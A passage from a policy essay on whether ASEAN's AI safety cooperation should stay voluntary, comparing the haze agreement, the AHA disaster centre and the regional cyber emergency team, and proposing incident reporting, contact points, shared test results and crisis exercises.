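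ASEAN AI Safe could eventually collect the members' views and ask for observer status in the international network. Until it opens, the working group is the obvious substitute, because every member has a seat and Singapore chairs it. Before each joint test, the group could ask every government which languages and uses it most wants covered. Laos might ask for medical questions in Lao, and Thailand for financial advice in Thai. Singapore's institute would take the list to the other institutes and report back on what they accepted.

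This would require no treaty and little money. It would give Singapore a real claim to speak for the region on testing, and give the other members a way to complain if it failed to do so. The institutes may still reject a language because it lacks annotators, but the partners that have promised training would then know which language needs them.

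## Is voluntary cooperation enough?

ASEAN's record gives little reason to think that a binding treaty on AI would make people safer by itself. Its members adopted a binding agreement on smoke from forest fires in 2002, but in October 2026 smoke hung over Kuala Lumpur again. Voluntary cooperation has serious gaps too. No ASEAN text on AI obliges a member to warn its neighbours about a dangerous system, and no regional body is responsible for acting in an AI crisis.

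### The case for staying voluntary

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks roadmaps, declarations and working groups suit countries with so little in common. Poorer members can take part and catch up without having to regulate prematurely. If ASEAN copied the duties in Vietnam's AI law into a treaty, Myanmar would have to stay out or accept duties it could not fulfil.

Voluntary texts are also easier to change. ASEAN's digital ministers extended their guide to generative AI within a year, whereas the parties to the haze agreement have adopted no protocols in 24 years.

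Singapore plans to continue in this way when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. In a June 2026 speech in Jakarta, Josephine Teo promised to align members' approaches to AI governance and make it easier to move data across borders, Baharudin reported. Her main priority was to help small firms, workers and governments use AI. She did not propose binding rules, and "align" could mean accepting one another's test results or merely using the same vocabulary. The leaders' November declaration on small firms similarly encourages voluntary frameworks that follow national law and recognised international standards, according to Asianet Newsable.

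The Lowy Institute does not think voluntary principles are enough on their own. It warns that they may be a stopgap, and that members could drift towards European, American or Chinese rules. It wants a regional mechanism to review whether governments apply the principles, a national AI office in each country, and funding and technical help for countries that are behind.

### The case against

In the CSIS analysis, Hpone Thit Htoo argues that the lack of binding enforcement may weaken ASEAN's guides as a deterrent and lead members to apply them less consistently. Differing national rules also encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to the country with the loosest rules. Htoo cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models there on American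 chips that the United States restricts for export to China.

This is good evidence that developers will move computing to avoid a rule. But the rule was an American export control and the engineers went to Malaysia for the chips, so the case does not show that anyone chose a country for its weak AI safety law. A supplier that sells a high-risk system in Vietnam has to follow Vietnamese law wherever its head office is, so moving to Vientiane would not exempt it. Arbitrage is a greater danger with activities such as training a model or running a scam, which can serve or harm people from any location.

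Htoo also accepts that members differ so much in readiness that uniform regulation may be "impractical, if not impossible". CSIS and the Lowy Institute therefore partly agree, since both want more consistency without expecting identical laws.

Indonesia wants a joint framework too. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, argued in June that AI's risks affect the whole region and that members should manage them collectively without slowing AI development, according to Astro Awani. The outlet does not say whether the framework should be binding, so a third voluntary guide would satisfy the request as well as a treaty would.

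The lack of a duty to report and of anyone to act in a crisis seems to me a weightier objection than arbitrage.

ASEAN governments have raised both problems themselves. Lee reported that Singapore's Tan Kiat How called in September for incident reporting and for communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense". At the Manila summit in November, Vietnam's prime minister, Lê Minh Hưng, urged ASEAN to finish rules on coordination and communication in emergencies, according to Thanh Niên's *ASEAN cùng vượt qua những 'con sóng lớn'* (2026). Hưng was talking about crises in general, but responding to an AI-enabled attack on several countries' banks would require the same rules.

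### The haze agreement

The ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution covers smoke that drifts across borders from land and forest fires. Most of these fires are in Indonesia, where burning is a cheap way to clear land for plantations. The agreement, in force since 2003, obliges members to cooperate, share information and take measures against haze. ASEAN cannot penalise a member that fails to do so, according to The Straits Times' *Why has ASEAN struggled to tackle haze*, and members settle disputes by consultation or negotiation.

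Ong Keng Yong, a former ASEAN secretary-general, and Jemilah Mahmood, who founded the aid group MERCY Malaysia, argue in *ASEAN has the tools to tackle the haze crisis* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) that the law is adequate but poorly enforced. They read Article 3 as an obligation to ensure that activities at home do not harm neighbours. The treaty text published by ASEAN is a little softer. The parties "shall be guided by" the principles in the article, which gives a reluctant government some room to argue.

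Indonesia did not ratify the agreement until 2014. The World Bank estimated that fires the next year cost the country $16.1 billion. ASEAN then missed its target of a haze-free region by 2020 and set a new one for 2030. By late August 2026, nearly 900,000 hectares had burned in Indonesia, and on 13 October fine particle levels in Kuala Lumpur reached more than ten times the World Health Organization's daily guideline.

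The institutions are also weak. The agreement provided for a coordinating centre, but its secretariat office opened in Jakarta only in April 2026. The centre will not legally exist until six members ratify a separate agreement, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair*. The haze fund is voluntary, and its initial target was $500,000. Indonesia's losses in 2015 were about 32,000 times that amount.

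Chan (2019) explains in *Is regional environmentalism not fully appreciated under Asean agreement?* that the centre is supposed to gather equipment and experts from all the parties once a national authority declares an emergency. Help with the fires still needs Indonesia's consent. On 19 October 2026, Indonesia told Singapore that it could manage without foreign assistance. Two days later, Malaysia said that Indonesia had agreed to accept Malaysian help.

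The monitoring part of the system works well. A meteorological centre in Singapore has tracked fires and issued warnings since 1993, and it can do this from satellite images without anyone's permission. "We have become much better at tracking fires than preventing them," Simon Tay of the Singapore Institute of International Affairs told The Straits Times. Proving who is responsible for a fire requires land records and an investigation on the ground, which national authorities control. AI investigators face a similar difficulty, since they may recognise a deepfake long before they can prove who made it.

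The haze agreement may still have done some good. Dry El Niño years make the fires worse, and nobody knows how much land would have burned without the agreement. Supporters of binding rules can also reply that the agreement has no penalties, so its failure is weak evidence about a treaty that has them. That is a fair point, but Indonesia would have had to consent to the penalties.

Singapore has tried to work around the problem with its own law, which since 2014 has allowed it to act against companies that cause haze in Singapore, even if the fires are abroad. In October 2026 it sent notices to ten such companies. Enforcement is difficult because the evidence is in Indonesia, and a Singaporean court warrant against a company director led to a diplomatic dispute in 2016.

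The two governments took a more promising step on 27 October 2026, when they announced a joint task force to investigate companies linked to the fires. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed opening it to the rest of ASEAN. The Straits Times' *Why ASEAN has struggled to tackle haze* reports that Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's secretary-general, supported the idea and said countries should start without waiting for all 11 members. Governments join such a task force voluntarily, but it helps them enforce binding laws.

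### The disaster centre

The AHA Centre in Jakarta coordinates ASEAN's help after disasters. Ong and Jemilah consider it the model for haze, and Malaysia wanted to bring haze under the same disaster framework. But the centre is a poor argument for purely voluntary cooperation, because it also works under a binding treaty. Governments negotiated that treaty in four months after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, so ASEAN can agree on binding rules quickly after a severe enough shock.

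The centre can send assistance only if the affected country asks for it or consents. Members have prepared for this with standard procedures for joint relief operations and a regional system for emergency supplies. In 2018, the centre supported Indonesia's own response to the earthquake and tsunami in Central Sulawesi. Ong and Jemilah believe that the centre earned governments' trust by being useful without overriding them.

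Their account is plausible, but Ong was secretary-general when the treaty was negotiated, and one well-known operation is not enough to judge the centre's performance. Neither their article nor the leaders' May 2026 statement, published by ASEAN, gives the centre's staff numbers, budget or response times. The leaders evidently thought the existing system was too slow, because they supported a new framework to improve the "timeliness and effectiveness" of disaster response, with standby arrangements and easier access to emergency money. The centre also depends partly on outside support, which Japan promised in November to keep providing, according to Daily Tribune.

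Indonesia accepted the centre's support in 2018 but declined Singapore's firefighters in 2026, although its consent was necessary both times. One likely reason is that nobody blames a government for an earthquake, whereas foreign firefighters draw attention to its failure to control burning. This explanation is incomplete, since Indonesia accepted aircraft from Singapore and Malaysia during the 2015 fires.

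### The cyber emergency team

The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) is the closest precedent for ASEAN AI Safe. It is voluntary, the digital ministers approved its framework, and one member, Singapore, hosts it. Singapore opened the CERT's premises in October 2024 and will pay up to $10.1 million over ten years, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity*.

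The ASEAN Regional CERT helps national CERTs, the technical teams that deal with cyberattacks in each country, share information and train together. Under a draft ASEAN strategy, it must not take over their work. If ransomware shut down a hospital in Manila, the Philippine team would respond, and the regional team could warn the other members. A task force of members guides the regional team's work and first met in August 2024, with Malaysia in the chair, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Regional CERT Launched in Singapore* (2024).

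It took a long time to set up. ASEAN endorsed the idea in its cybersecurity strategy for 2017–2020, and MITRE, an American non-profit, studied its feasibility in 2019. In October 2026, two years after it opened, strengthening its operations was still among the aims of ASEAN's newest cybersecurity strategy, according to JawaPos' *Kejahatan Siber Kian Kompleks dan Lintas Negara, BSSN Dorong Penguatan Ketahanan* (2026). There seems to be no public count of the warnings it has passed on or the attacks it has helped to stop. The delay to ASEAN AI Safe is unremarkable by comparison.

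### What went with results

| | Haze agreement | AHA Centre | Regional CERT | ASEAN AI Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Binding, no penalties | Works under a binding treaty | None | None |
| Staff | Secretariat office; centre not yet in force | Standing centre, size not stated | Premises and a task force, size not stated | None announced |
| Budget | Voluntary fund, first target $500,000 | Not stated; Japan contributes | Up to $10.1 million over ten years | None announced |
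| Trigger for action | Emergency declared by a national authority | Request or consent of the affected state | None published | None published |
| Measured results | Missed its 2020 target; tracks fires well | No overall measure; supported the 2018 Sulawesi response | None published | None |

Legal force does not explain the differences, because the haze agreement and the disaster treaty are both binding and both require the affected state's consent to foreign help. The AHA Centre and the fire-tracking centre were permanent organisations with clear tasks, and neither had to make a government restrict its own industries. The regional CERT had secure funding, but that alone did not produce visible results.

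Three cases can prove very little. Smoke, earthquakes and malware are different problems, the evidence for the AHA Centre comes largely from its supporters, and the CERT is only two years old. None of the three has penalties, so comparing them cannot show whether penalties would work. The comparison does give reason to doubt that a treaty is enough, or that opening a voluntary network is enough to make it useful.

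If the pattern holds for AI, voluntary cooperation should work best where a government wants help. Laos, for example, would gladly accept a test of its medical chatbot. Cooperation should work worst where a government would have to act against its own police, a profitable data-centre industry or politically connected scam compounds. A treaty without penalties would probably not do much better in those cases. National laws, enforced jointly by the few countries most affected, look more promising.

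### Four modest steps

Incident reporting is one of several measures proposed by officials and researchers that need no treaty. Like Singapore's proposed international pilot, an ASEAN scheme would require each member to have an office that receives reports and to protect companies that make them. Members would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. No ASEAN scheme for AI has begun. Voluntary reporting would also tend to miss the worst cases, because a company with a lot to hide has the least reason to report. Members could instead make reporting compulsory under their own laws, perhaps starting with banks.

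Named contact points would cost almost nothing. Each government needs an official and a deputy who can be reached by telephone at night and can share basic facts without waiting for a minister's approval. The regional CERT's planned functions include a network of cybersecurity contacts, and members could add someone who understands AI models. No list of AI contacts has been announced.

A formal channel doesn't help if governments are too polite to use it. The haze agreement lets an affected country ask another for information and consultations. Yet Indonesia's foreign ministry said it had received no formal complaint from its neighbours, even though Malaysia had declared a haze emergency in Sarawak, according to Berita Harian's *Jerebu masalah bersama, Asean ada jalan tanganinya* (2026), a Malay version of Ong and Jemilah's article. They want affected countries to send a written request every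 haze season, so that asking becomes routine and doesn't seem like an accusation. Monthly test calls could make it routine for governments to use their AI contacts too.

**Shared test results** are the furthest along, mainly because Singapore publishes its red-teaming reports and takes part in joint tests. The other members would need to contribute their own results, use a common format and agree on who may see details that could help an attacker. Tan wants countries to be more consistent about what they measure, especially in models that could assist cyberattacks or biological research.

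Crisis exercises take a few days of officials' time and some willingness to look unprepared to neighbouring governments. ASEAN's leaders asked for simulation exercises as part of the new disaster framework, and the CERT's planned functions include regional cyber exercises. For AI, the best-documented effort is still AI Safety Asia's discussion in New Delhi, which was not an ASEAN exercise. The simplest start would be to include a scenario with a deepfake or a runaway AI agent in the next cyber exercise.

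Singapore could promote all four steps as chair, though Teo's June speech, as reported, did not include any of them in its plans for ASEAN. Singapore could also adopt the Lowy Institute's idea of a regional review, which has a precedent in cybersecurity. On 26 November 2026 ASEAN's cybersecurity coordinating committee held its annual review in Hanoi, and Vietnam proposed that members share their national results, according to Báo Mới's *Việt Nam chủ trì Hội nghị Uỷ ban Điều phối An ninh* (2026). The committee will report to the digital ministers, who are also responsible for ASEAN AI Safe. The ministers could ask for a similar yearly review of AI, and publish how many incidents each member reported and how quickly its contact answered a test call.
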